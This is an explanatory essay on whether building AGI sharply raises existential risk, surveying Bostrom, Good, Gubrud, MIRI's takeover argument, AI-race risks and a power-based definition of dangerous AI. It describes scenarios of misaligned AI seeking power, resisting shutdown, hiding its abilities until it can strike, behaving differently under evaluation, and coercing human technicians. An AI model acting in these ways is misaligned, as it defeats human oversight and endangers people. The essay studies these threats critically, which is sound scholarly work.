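# Artificial general intelligence in the existential risk literature, and the claim that building it sharply raises the risk to humanity

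## What existential risk and AGI mean, and how the two were joined

An existential risk is a risk that humanity will go extinct, or survive but permanently lose most of its potential. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the cognitive work humans can, at about human level or better. Many writers on existential risk accept the AGI premise, the claim that developing AGI would greatly increase the danger from AI. Some treat AGI as the event that will determine whether humanity survives.

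The premise developed around a small academic field that studies human extinction. *Democratising Risk*, a book chapter about the field, dates the methodical study of the subject to the past two decades. The field aims to identify the risks, trace their causes, work out what they mean ethically and find ways to prevent them. The risks it studies include nuclear war, engineered viruses, asteroid impacts and AGI. AGI is unusual among them because people do not agree on what it is. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker NVIDIA, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man cited a definition or a test.

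### Extinction and other ways to lose the future

The usual definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which applies the term to risks whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom reached this definition by sorting risks by scope and intensity. Scope is how many people a disaster affects, from one person to everyone, and intensity is whether its victims can recover. An existential risk is global in scope, and humanity could not recover from the outcome. A conventional world war or a Nazi-style empire lasting ten years would be horrible, but neither meets the definition because humanity could eventually recover.

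Eleven years later Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, tightened the wording so that only *premature* extinction counts, and only the loss of *desirable* potential. He also split existential risk into four classes:

- **Human extinction**, before humanity reaches technological maturity, meaning productivity and control over nature close to the maximum possible.
- **Permanent stagnation**, in which humanity survives but never reaches that maturity.
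- **Flawed realization**, in which it gets there in a way that is dismal and beyond repair.
- **Subsequent ruination**, in which it gets there with good prospects and then ruins them.

Bostrom noted that most discussion up to then had dealt only with extinction. This is a serious omission for AI, because a system that took control, or a few people who controlled such a system, might leave everyone else alive but unable to change anything. This is disempowerment, humanity's lasting loss of the ability to steer its own future, and it can happen with or without extinction. Bostrom's 2002 paper already describes a version in which a small group chooses the goals of the first superintelligence, and the world from then on reflects that group's peculiar values.

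In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) rejects an extinction-only definition for the same reason. One of her examples is an oppressive regime that uses advanced technology to control the whole world permanently. She also shows that requiring permanence creates a problem, because people living just after an AI-assisted takeover could not be certain that it would last. If a catastrophe is an event that actually destroys most of the future's value, they could not tell whether one had happened. Greaves therefore leans towards defining catastrophe by expected value, so that a takeover can qualify as soon as it drastically lowers the value the future can reasonably be expected to have.

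AI raises a further difficulty that asteroids do not. Bostrom wrote "Earth-originating intelligent life" rather than "human beings" to include descendants who had altered themselves beyond recognition. Taken literally, though, the phrase might also cover a machine that had killed everybody. Greaves accepts something close to this, holding that if artificial successors were as intelligent and as sentient as people, their takeover need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. In ordinary usage, which the argument over AGI mostly follows, human extinction counts as an existential catastrophe whatever comes afterwards.

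### Generality and level of ability

Definitions of AGI usually start by contrasting it with narrow AI, as does *Artificial general intelligence*, a reference entry from the engineers' association IEEE. A narrow system may translate, predict the structure of proteins or play a game very well, but it cannot apply what it has learned to other tasks. An AGI's competence would carry over from task to task. Generality is the breadth of tasks a system can handle, which is separate from how well it does each of them.

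A system can be superhuman but narrow, or general but weak. Musser illustrates this in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* with pocket calculators and the first large language models. A pocket calculator beats every human at arithmetic but is useless for anything else. The first large language models, which learned to predict the next word of a text, were barely articulate, yet people could ask them about almost anything. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google whom Musser interviewed, dates AGI from those early models. Under the more common definition, which also requires roughly human-level performance, they were general but not intelligent enough to count as AGI.

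Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive domains, so a calculator or chess program doesn't qualify, however far it surpasses us at its one task. AGI has the same breadth but a lower threshold of ability, the human level. Ben Goertzel, a researcher who did much to popularise the term AGI, told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point". Generality is also a matter of degree. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel concedes that no real system will ever be totally general, since each will be better at some problems than at others. Attempts to measure generality have multiplied, including a framework that scores systems on ten cognitive domains (Fortune, 2026).

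In practice, people conflate the two dimensions, breadth and ability. Agüera y Arcas says that many who now talk of AGI mean superintelligence. Official language has become even looser. Landymore (2026) reported in *Trump Addresses United Nations* that in September 2026 President Trump announced that the United States now calls artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence" in all official documents, a label that covers every AI system, however weak. This confusion affects the AGI premise because someone who says that AGI is dangerous may be worried about breadth, ability or both, and the argument differs in each case.

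### From Good's machine to Gubrud's war

The worry about AGI is older than the term. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine", one able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

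Later writers constantly repeat that passage but seldom mention how the paper begins. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He wanted the machine built soon, even though his paper gave the field its best-known argument for alarm. The blogger jefftk (2026), in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, thinks Good feared that people would kill themselves off without it.

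The term "artificial general intelligence" appeared in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about war that Mark Gubrud, of the University of Maryland's physics department, wrote for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud (1997) defined advanced AGI as systems that match or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire and reason with general knowledge, and can stand in for a person in essentially any industrial or military operation. They need not be conscious or resemble a brain. Gubrud cared about whether they could replace people in jobs from running a mine to planning a battle.

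Gubrud argued that people, more than materials or technology, limit how fast a country can arm. They tire, make mistakes, go home at night and sometimes refuse to fight senseless wars. If machines replaced them, the military economy could run without delay or resistance. A fully automated production system could also, in principle, build more of itself, so arsenals could grow by doubling. A country that started one doubling late would face an enemy with twice its forces, so every rival would have a reason to start early. Once large forces sat close together at sea and in space, each side would also have a reason to strike first. Gubrud had developed most of this argument for self-replicating nanotechnology, but he held that AI could bring about the same dilemma without it, and he thought the two together would be the worst case.

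Gubrud's warning, the earliest known about AGI under that name, is about states, and it would hold even if every system did exactly what its owners wanted. He discussed the idea that AI might improve itself beyond human control, but he was more frightened by a technology "committed to warfare and divided against itself". Much of the later literature relies on misalignment, in which a system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend, though the AGI premise does not strictly require it.

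### The revival of the term and the philosophers' version

Gubrud's phrase did not catch on, and others arrived at it independently. Around 2002 Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too provocative, so he emailed friends to ask for alternatives. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel disliked the existing term, "strong AI", because it implied that everyone else's AI was weak and because philosophers already used it for a thesis about whether machines have minds. "General" also echoed the *g* factor, the general intelligence that IQ tests try to measure. The book took the name (Goertzel dates it to 2005, though scholars also cite it as 2007). Goertzel did not learn of Gubrud's paper until someone showed it to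 him some years after the name was chosen.

The editors wanted a name for a research programme. The warnings came from other people, who for some time used other terms. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom thanks Gubrud for comments and cites him on arms races in nanotechnology, but does not use the term AGI. The AI danger he describes is a "badly programmed superintelligence", whose makers give it the wrong goals by mistake. In his example, it is asked to solve a mathematical problem, turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device and kills the person who asked. Bostrom tentatively ranked a list of dangers by how likely each was to cause extinction, and put this one fourth, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might be living.

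Over the next two decades, AI came to rank higher among existential risks. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that people misjudge how AI will progress because they picture intelligence as a scale running from the village idiot to Einstein. He placed those two at almost the same point on a scale of all possible minds, and thought an AI might cross the gap between them very quickly. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) developed the concern into a sustained argument, in which machines reach human level, go on to superintelligence, and may by then be powerful enough that a mistake in their goals cannot be undone. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) argues that if researchers built a general system that surpassed people in almost every domain,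 humanity would give up the position that now lets it control its own fate. Ord ranks AI that does not share human values as the largest existential risk of the coming century.

By then the term "AGI" had become hard to separate from the danger. Good, Yudkowsky and Bostrom had been writing about machines far above human level, while Goertzel and Legg had used the name for machines with abilities as broad as a human's. "AGI" came to cover both, and people applied arguments about one kind of machine to the other.

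### What the journals contained

In *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence*, McLean, Read and colleagues (2021) used a systematic review, a structured literature search of the kind used in medicine, to assess how much research had been done on these risks by 2020. In August 2020 they searched three databases for peer-reviewed journal articles on the risks of AI at human level and above. The search returned 136 records. After removing duplicates and screening the rest, they kept 11 articles and added five from those articles' reference lists, for a total of 16.

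They sorted the risks in these articles into six groups:

- AGI removing itself from its owners' control
- unsafe goals, whether people supply them or the system develops them
- the development of unsafe AGI, for instance in a race to be first
- poor ethics, morals or values
- inadequate management, including risk standards and laws that cannot cope
- existential risks, meaning dangers to humanity as a whole

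Half of the 16 articles were philosophical discussions. Five used models, including a fault tree of the ways a superintelligence could cause a catastrophe and a contest model of the race to build AGI. Two examined existing legal and risk-management frameworks, and one surveyed the public. Only three described what their AGI would do, such as work in particular professions or industries. The other 13 discussed a generic system with no stated tasks. McLean and colleagues, who come largely from safety science, regard this as a serious weakness because most formal methods of risk assessment require a description of the tasks a system performs and the goals it pursues. They also complain that the articles used at least half a dozen names for machine intelligence at or above human level.

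The figure of 16 articles understates the size of the field because the reviewers left out books, conference papers and preprints. That excluded Bostrom's and Ord's books, Yudkowsky's chapter and the places where computer scientists normally publish. An earlier narrative review of catastrophic AGI risk, which McLean and colleagues cite, had 314 references, fewer than a third of them to peer-reviewed journal articles. McLean and colleagues' review does support the narrower conclusion that scholars had argued about AGI risk at length but rarely modelled it, and that few had specified what they meant by AGI.

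McLean and colleagues also state the AGI premise themselves, but they mix generality with ability. They write that narrow AI can create safety risks but at present poses no significant threat to humanity, whereas AGI may pose an existential one. That distinction is based on generality. But the reason they give is the difficulty of controlling an agent "substantially more intelligent than us", which concerns ability. Their opening sentence also describes AGI as something expected to exceed human intelligence in every respect, which most people would call superintelligence.

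### Three readings of the AGI premise

"Developing AGI greatly increases the existential risk from AI" can mean at least three things. The sections that follow test all of them.

On the **difference reading**, the premise means that an existential catastrophe from AI is much more likely if somebody builds AGI than if nobody does. This sounds like the plain meaning, but a fair comparison must hold everything else as steady as possible and change only the decision to build. Otherwise, if the likeliest reason for AGI never arriving were a nuclear war that wrecked the computer industry, futures without AGI would look very dangerous for reasons unrelated to whether abstaining from it is safe. For such questions, Greaves recommends "imaging", which shifts the probability of each possible world onto the most similar world where the event in question occurs. It also matters whether "not built" means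 not this century or never. On Bostrom's definitions, a humanity that never reaches technological maturity has already suffered an existential catastrophe, and he counts the ability to create superintelligent minds as part of that maturity. The systematic review doesn't help assess this reading, because McLean and colleagues assumed from the outset that AGI will be created.

The **threshold reading** holds that risk rises steeply near human-level generality, rather than climbing smoothly as AI becomes more capable. The difference reading can be true without it, because if risk grows steadily with capability, AGI is still riskier than earlier AI. The older sources only partly support the threshold reading. Gubrud expected AI to evolve through odd forms, "bypassing human equivalence", with no clear moment of arrival. Bostrom wrote in a footnote that the chance of extermination in a conventional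 war with roughly human-equivalent robots was extremely small. For him, the danger began well above human level. Placing the jump at AGI requires one of two further claims, either of which could be false without the other. The first is that human-level systems lead quickly to superintelligence. The second, in line with Gubrud, is that risk jumps once machines can replace the last people whose cooperation an economy or an army needs.

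The **net reading** counts every danger, including those AGI might remove. On this reading, building AGI raises existential risk only if it increases the risk from AI by more than it reduces the risk from everything else, ignoring the small overlap between the two. As an invented example, suppose that without AGI the risk is 1% from AI and 10% from all other sources, and that with AGI these figures become 6% and 4%. The claim that AGI raises the risk is then true on the difference reading, because the risk from AI has risen sixfold, but false on the net reading, because total risk has fallen from 11% to 10%.

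Good's opening sentence amounts to a bet that building the machine early would lower the overall risk to humanity, and Bostrom made a similar bet in 2002. He wanted superintelligence early because, he argued, humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and a superintelligence that already existed could advise on policy and speed up defences against nanotechnology. Developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. Bostrom's argument depends on the machine being safe enough to take advice from, which is also what Good assumed when he made docility a condition.

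## The case that AGI is the point where the risk jumps

Good's hopes for the ultraintelligent machine depended on its being docile. The people who make the strongest case for the AGI premise think that nobody knows how to build a docile one. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue this in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book whose title is also its conclusion. MIRI's *The Problem*, an essay mainly by Rob Bensinger, covers the same ground more briefly, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had argued along similar lines in 2014. As a list of steps, the argument runs:

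1. People can build AGI, and AI won't stop improving once it reaches human level.
2. AGI can do AI research, so superintelligence soon follows.
3. Developers can't reliably give a superintelligence the goals they intend.
4. Power helps with most goals, so a superintelligence with the wrong goals would seek it.
5. It could take power from humanity.
6. Humanity could never get that power back.

If all six steps hold, building AGI with anything like today's methods probably ends in an existential catastrophe. From step 3 onwards the argument is about superintelligence, so it doesn't assume that a machine with the abilities of an ordinary office worker could conquer the world. It therefore places the jump in risk at AGI only if the gap between AGI and superintelligence in step 2 is short.

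### Past human level

The leading AI companies say they are trying to build AI general enough to do anything a human can. MIRI wrote in 2025 that it would be "moderately surprised" if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away. More importantly, it claims that AI can go beyond human level. The birth canal limited the size of the human brain because it could widen only so far before it interfered with walking, whereas engineers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. Transistors also switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. These comparisons show that hardware can far exceed the brain's limits, but not how hard it is to find software that uses it.

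Good reached a similar conclusion by thinking about cost. In August 1962 B. V. Bowden said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by having children. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intelligence would be uneconomical. But he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent one for double the money. He offered no calculation for the doubling, and much of the later argument depends on the step from human-level to ultraintelligent machines being about that small.

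MIRI's best example of a small step is the board game Go. Within a year, AI went from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the best. MIRI generalises from cases like this that AI far surpasses people at a task as soon as it can do the task at all, or very soon afterwards. In comments on *The Problem* on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that this had so far been false of chess, image recognition and much else. Chess programs did play for decades before one beat the world champion. A defender of the essay conceded that the passage was "decidedly hyperbolic".

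Narrow systems support only part of this first step. They passed human level at Go years ago, which shows that human ability is not a ceiling on that task, but this did not lead to any loss of control. The argument depends on a single system passing human level across the whole range of tasks.

### From AGI to superintelligence

Good's intelligence explosion begins when a machine that surpasses people at all intellectual activities designs a better one. He considered an objection from a science fiction story, in which a machine refuses to design its successor for fear of losing its job. He answered that the machine could instead improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

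An AGI can by definition do everything humans can, so it can design machines, which is the one ability the argument requires. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program, had no such ability. In three days it went from knowing nothing about Go to being able to beat any human, without studying a single human game. But it became no better at designing Go programs, chips, or anything else that might have produced a further gain. An AGI could work on those problems, because humans already do.

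An intelligence explosion does not strictly require full generality. A system that was superb at AI research and mediocre at everything else could start the same loop, and its successors might be general even if it wasn't. Supporters of the argument can reply that AI research is a broad job, which mixes mathematics, programming, experimental design and judgement about what to try next. That breadth makes generality a likely route to an intelligence explosion.

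Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe several loops that could reinforce one another. AI might improve AI software, design better chips, and help factories make those chips at scale. They think the early stages are arguably visible already in how much AI engineering coding agents now do. They also cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which more than half the participants thought it at least as likely as not that technology would advance over ten times faster in the five years after AI outperforms humans at most tasks. Growth models can be used to study whether such loops would speed up or die away. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that sceptics expect procurement and production to slow progress.

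### Goals that nobody chose

Even a superintelligence would be harmless if it had the right goals. Good covered this condition in half a sentence, while Bostrom devoted much of his book to it. He argued that intelligence and goals are independent, so almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any goal. A superintelligence might fully understand what people value and still pursue something else.

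MIRI expects AI systems to end up with the wrong goals because of how companies now make them. Engineers run a training process that adjusts a neural network until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing in its goals directly, and many different goals could produce the same good behaviour. MIRI compares this with evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving descendants but gave us a taste for sweet and fatty food. That taste tracked good nutrition until people invented junk food. A superintelligence would likewise have options it never had in training, and its goals might then lead it to act in ways its developers had not foreseen.

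In Bostrom's 2002 example, a machine turns the solar system into a calculator while doing what somebody asked. MIRI thinks the field is far from being able to build even a machine that fails in this way, because developers can't reliably give an AI any particular goal, good or bad.

All this assumes that a superintelligence would have goals. MIRI argues that solving problems over a long period is practically the same as pursuing a goal, because unexpected events keep disrupting plans and only a system that keeps returning to its target will finish the job. Such a system doesn't need desires or feelings. Stockfish, the leading chess program, has neither, yet it adapts to whatever its opponent does and always plays to win.

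Stockfish also shows how narrowness protects us. It has no equivalent of fairness or mercy, but this doesn't matter because its goal concerns only the chessboard. It captures pieces and restricts its opponent's moves because doing so helps it win. A general system might acquire money, computing power and freedom from interference because they would help it achieve its goal. MIRI argues that if that goal were to move a ball up a hill, a person in the way would be an obstacle just as a wall would, and so would anyone who tried to shut the system down or change its goal. Stockfish never resists a shutdown because its model of the world, unlike a general system's, would include neither people nor an off switch.

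MIRI argues that developers could not simply remove an AGI's tendency to resist interference, because it would come from the same persistence that makes the system useful on long tasks. Philosophers call the underlying idea instrumental convergence, and its critics dispute how much follows from it.

### Taking power and keeping it

Bostrom calls a lead big enough to allow complete world domination a "decisive strategic advantage". MIRI thinks a superintelligence would gain one through better technology, just as a modern army would beat an eleventh-century one. MIRI asks readers to picture a superintelligence as, at a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed and so get through about two hundred years of thinking in a week.

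MIRI calls this two hundred years of scientific *progress*, which is too strong because, as its essay goes on to explain, experiments take time however fast the experimenter thinks. MIRI replies that fast thinkers would plan carefully, simulate what they could, and favour tiny machines or engineered microbes, which allow much quicker experiments. Nobody knows how much this would shorten the delays.

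The danger from a superhuman system depends heavily on the breadth of its abilities. A chess program can beat anybody alive at chess, but people can still turn it off. A system that was superhuman only at hacking could do enormous damage, but people would still be better than it at diplomacy, policing and repairing the computers. A superintelligence, by definition, would outperform people in almost every domain. MIRI also expects that it would conceal its abilities until it could strike decisively.

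Some people hope that a superintelligence would keep humans around as trading partners, because in economic theory even a party that is better at everything can gain from trade. MIRI counters that once cars did horses' work better, people stopped needing horses and slaughtered the surplus for glue.

If everyone died, the loss would be permanent. MIRI expects a superintelligence to cause this even without malice, since it could put the air, water, food and sunlight that people depend on to other uses. If people survived under its control, the loss could still last indefinitely. A system that can copy itself need not grow old and die like a human tyrant, or leave power to heirs who change course, and it would still have reason to prevent anyone from altering its goals. By contrast, when a narrow system fails, people can still switch it off and build a better one.

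### No second try

Engineers normally get new technology to work by letting it fail and then fixing it, but Yudkowsky and Soares think that superintelligence rules this out. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, divides AI development at the point where AI becomes able to kill everyone. Developers have to align the system Before that point, and the alignment has to hold After it, in conditions they can never thoroughly test. They can learn from methods that fail Before and try again, but nobody will be in a position to try again if the methods fail After.

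Suppose a company trains a system not to seek power, and the system behaves well in every test, but it couldn't have taken over in any of them. Until a real chance comes along, a system that would never take over behaves just like one that is waiting until it can win. MIRI compares such tests to giving someone power in a board game, where they know you are watching, to find out whether they would abuse it in real life. This problem, too, gets worse with generality. A Go program can't tell an evaluation from a real match, but Rendall and colleagues report that frontier AI systems frequently can tell when someone is testing them, and sometimes change their behaviour accordingly.

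*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, an essay, defends the claim with examples of engineering disasters. In 1982 NASA sent the Viking 1 lander on Mars a software update to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and NASA lost contact for good. Engineers had expected faults and planned to correct them with updates, but this fault stopped the lander from receiving any. In 1993 NASA lost contact with the Mars Observer probe three days before it was to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked and built up over eleven months in zero gravity, conditions that no test on Earth could have reproduced exactly. In both cases the engineers had run many tests on many parts but had only one attempt at the mission.

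First attempts sometimes succeed. *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* gives the moon landing as an example, and explains that engineers manage this by practising in lower-stakes conditions that are similar enough to the real ones. Developers can also learn from failures short of catastrophe, such as a takeover attempt that they catch. One participant in a discussion of *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* suggested that a system with only a 10% chance of taking over might try anyway if it expected more powerful AIs to arrive later. A failed attempt could serve as a warning, although the same participant thought that a system almost certain to win would still be something new.

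The exchange under *The Problem* shows where the two sides disagree. One critic granted that the safe and dangerous conditions differ, but denied that methods which work in one will therefore probably fail in the other. A machine that works in America usually works in Australia, the critic argued, so somebody has to identify the change that would break the method. A defender replied that if two dozen things change, twelve show up early in weaker systems, and developers foresee another six, there are still six that they have neither seen nor foreseen.

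The critic also pointed out that scheming against developers may well be easier than taking over the world. If so, systems should start to scheme while they are still too weak to take over, and developers could catch them and test remedies. Only evidence from real systems can settle whether scheming or the ability to take over would come first. If a superintelligence could take over, it is hard to deny that some system will be the first able to do so. The claim that alignment would fail on that system is separate and needs its own support.

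### War and racing between states

Gubrud's worry about rival states has a modern version. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race between the United States and China to reach AGI first carries three dangers: one country might overtake the other, the race might start a war, and humanity might lose control of the AI. Only the last of these involves misalignment, so the race could lead to catastrophe even if the AI is aligned.

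They describe several ways a race could lead to war. Faster weapons leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, which may tempt nuclear powers to delegate launch decisions to machines, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system. Governments can count planes and missiles but not AI capability, so both sides in a confrontation might expect to win. And a government that believed its rival was close to superintelligence might fear that the rival would soon be able to locate its submarines or stop all its missiles. Even a mistaken fear could make it quicker to strike in a crisis.

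Rendall and colleagues also give reasons for doubt. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over work that looks harmless. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues think the danger would be greatest if one side could see that the other's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion. They find that China does not yet appear bent on racing, and warn that American talk of a race could provoke one.

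Narrow AI is enough for some of these risks, since a launch system or a cyberweapon needn't be general. AGI raises the stakes because a rival that led in everything at once, rather than only in missile guidance, might win the whole contest. Unusually for a risk from AGI, the fear of such a lead could cause a war before anyone had built AGI, so a race towards it would be dangerous even if no one ever reached it.

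Not every outcome of a race would be an existential catastrophe. A race could lead to nuclear war, but humanity might recover, and losing a race is existential only if the winner can make its dominance permanent. Rendall and colleagues think it is reasonable to fear that superintelligence could sustain totalitarian rule. A race would also strengthen the main argument, because it would take time and money away from safety research, and the least cautious developer may finish first.

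### General intelligence as a danger to its owners

*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) traces the danger to general intelligence itself. Its "existential risk paradox" is that general intelligence appears to be the only biological strategy that threatens the survival of the species that has it. Horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years without endangering themselves. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old and has already found several ways to wipe itself out, most of them in the past century. Klotz thinks this happened because the reasoning that lets a species transform its environment also lets it destabilise that environment in ways it can't predict. Even a well-aligned AGI would have the same problem, and it might reach the dangerous stage much faster than we did.

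This argument depends more directly on breadth than any of the earlier arguments for the AGI premise. The evidence for it is thin because it comes from a single species, which has not gone extinct. Humans compare badly with horseshoe crabs because the crabs are famous survivors, and the comparison leaves out the countless unintelligent species that died out. Klotz also cites a finding that larger-brained mammals face a greater risk of extinction, but the causes are long gestation, late weaning and small litters, none of which applies to a machine. An intelligent species might also be able to stop an asteroid, which Klotz accepts as a fair but speculative point.

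Klotz argues only that the long-term survival value of general intelligence is "not empirically established", which is a more modest thesis than the title suggests. The case against AGI follows only if that value is negative. This is a reason to put the burden of proof on the builders of AGI, but it doesn't show that risk would jump when they succeeded.

### Which steps are in dispute

A review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares's book leaves open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman AI exists. People contest other parts of the argument too.

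| Step | What people dispute |
|---|---|
| 1. AGI is possible, and human level is no ceiling | Whether AGI has a recognisable arrival, and whether it is already here |
| 2. Superintelligence soon follows | How long AI would stay near human level |
| 3. Its goals would be wrong | Whether methods that work on weaker systems would keep working |
| 4. It would seek power | Whether real systems pursue goals in the single-minded way the argument assumes |
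| 5. It could take power | How much intelligence can achieve without factories, experiments and time |
| 6. The loss would be permanent | Very little, if the takeover is complete |

The timing in step 2 affects several other steps. If AIs about as good as humans at most work existed for some years before superintelligence, people could study them, use them for safety research and prepare. One of the critics on LessWrong estimated that a three-year window would make an AI takeover about three times less likely. A defender of MIRI's position doubted that such a window would change the conclusion, because people would still have to use those years well.

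## The case that danger depends on power and agency, not generality

MIRI argues that generality is dangerous because of the abilities it brings, such as seeing that people might switch the system off and finding ways to stop them. Other writers, some just as worried about AI, think it would be better to look for those abilities directly, because a system could have them without being general, and a general system could lack them.

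*Defining dangerous AI* (2025), a paper in the journal *AI and Ethics*, argues that the typical concept of AGI may be a poor way to pick out the AI systems that pose the greatest risks. Its main objection is that the concept leaves out the other agents around an AI system, which affect what the system can do and how it behaves. An agent is anything that acts in pursuit of a goal, which includes people, companies, governments and some AI systems.

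### Why other agents matter

Researchers usually judge how general a system is by giving it many different tasks and comparing its results with a person's. But what anyone can achieve in the world also depends on who helps, who resists and who wants the same things. An army that could conquer one neighbour in a week may be helpless against another.

The forum post *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* shows how a formal definition could take account of this. It starts from an existing measure of power for one agent acting alone, which is roughly how well the agent could expect to do on average across many possible goals. The post then extends this measure to several agents, using the example of a team project. Even if your own skills stay the same, your power depends on what your teammates do. It is as high as it can be, under some assumptions, if they always do whatever helps you most,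 and as low as it can be if they always do whatever hurts you most. The post bases its definition on a Nash equilibrium, in which each person's choices are the best response to everyone else's.

Formal work on AGI often leaves such complications for later. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) studies when an AGI would choose to confront humanity, but its results cover only one AGI and one human. It conjectures that in a world with several AGIs, even one that would lose nothing by seizing power could destabilise the whole system, because its first move might force people and other machines to react. People might also distrust one another's use of AGI, or try to play AGIs off against each other.

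### Power-intelligence and dangerous AI

*Defining dangerous AI* uses a simple formal model to define power-intelligence as an agent's capacity to exert influence over a "resemblance class" of multi-agent environments, meaning a set of similar situations that all contain other agents. Power-intelligence measures a system's influence, regardless of how many tasks it can do. A system that talks one careless bank clerk into a transfer but would fail with most other clerks has little influence across the class.

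The paper then examines relations between agents in an environment, including competition, dependence and complementarity. In ordinary usage, two agents compete when they want something they can't both have. One depends on another when it can't get what it wants without the other's help. They complement each other when each achieves more because of what the other contributes, as a surgeon and an anaesthetist do.

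The paper defines a dangerous AI as one that combines high power-intelligence with relations that might give it an incentive to harm other agents. Both conditions are necessary, since a hostile system with no influence can't do much harm, and an influential one with nothing to gain by harming people isn't dangerous in this sense. A system can therefore become dangerous without itself changing, for instance because it no longer needs people's help.

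*Defining dangerous AI* claims that this concept is more informative about existential risk than either AGI or the "power-seeking" intelligence that others write about. Knowing that a system is an AGI reveals little about its influence, because an AGI could fall anywhere on the scale that *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) uses to grade how much AI agents can change their surroundings. The scale runs from zero, for a system that can only observe, to one, for a system with close to complete control of its environment. The paper also distinguishes systems that act only in a simulation, systems that affect the world through people who act on their output, and systems that can move physical objects themselves.

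The comparison with power-seeking is plausible too, because an AI that gains power doesn't necessarily take it from anybody. A medical AI might become very influential by curing diseases and give people more control over their lives. We also can't always predict what an agent will do from knowing that it seeks power, since *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) proves that no notion of power ranks all the options an agent might face, though it says the idea will probably be more useful for agents that could gain near-absolute power.

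The definition requires an incentive to harm, so it misses AIs that could cause a catastrophe without one. *Trust and Cooperation* suggests that the existential threat is "super-power", not superintelligence, because it comes from putting an AI of well below human intelligence in control of something like a nuclear arsenal. Such a system might launch by mistake. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise notes that a system with fairly limited abilities can have large effects if it is widely deployed or has a critical operational role. It's unclear whether a measure of a system's own capacity for influence should include power that its owners gave it. But a search for AGI would also miss these systems.

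### An illustration with three systems

In a hypothetical case, Rival and Tenant are copies of the same AI model. Both match skilled people at all ten kinds of cognitive work considered, from law to engineering, and both have the goal of running as many calculations as possible. Rival owns automated power stations and chip factories, so it competes with people for land and electricity. Tenant owns nothing and depends on people to supply its electricity and replace its broken parts.

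A third system, Broker, can do only three of the ten kinds of work: predicting what people will do, negotiating, and planning over several years. It beats the best teams of people at all three. It runs an investment fund that competes with companies and governments for scarce resources, and it hires people to do the work it can't do.

| | Rival | Tenant | Broker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of work at human level or above | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
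| Is it an AGI? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Influence if people resist | Considerable | Small | Very large |
| Does it gain by harming people? | Yes | Not while it needs them | Yes |

Someone looking for AGI would worry equally about Rival and Tenant and overlook Broker, whereas someone using the definition of dangerous AI would worry most about Broker and least about Tenant.

Tenant is safe only while it needs people. If it could buy robots to do the repairs, it would be in much the same position as Rival, without new training or a change of goal. Dependence also protects people from extinction better than from disempowerment, because a system that needs people, like a farmer who needs cattle, has a reason to keep them alive but not to leave them free. If hospitals and banks came to rely on Tenant, it might threaten to stop work unless its technicians obeyed it.

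Broker's position is also mixed, because it competes with some people but depends on its employees, who could notice what it was doing and leave.

### Danger without AGI, and AGI without danger

Generality is necessary for danger if no narrow system could cause an existential catastrophe, and sufficient if every general system would pose a serious risk of one. If anyone could build Broker, it would show that generality isn't necessary. Tenant suggests that it isn't sufficient, as does a system that only predicts what a skilled person would do next and then does it. Such a system might have a person's full range of abilities without being any more of a threat than that person.

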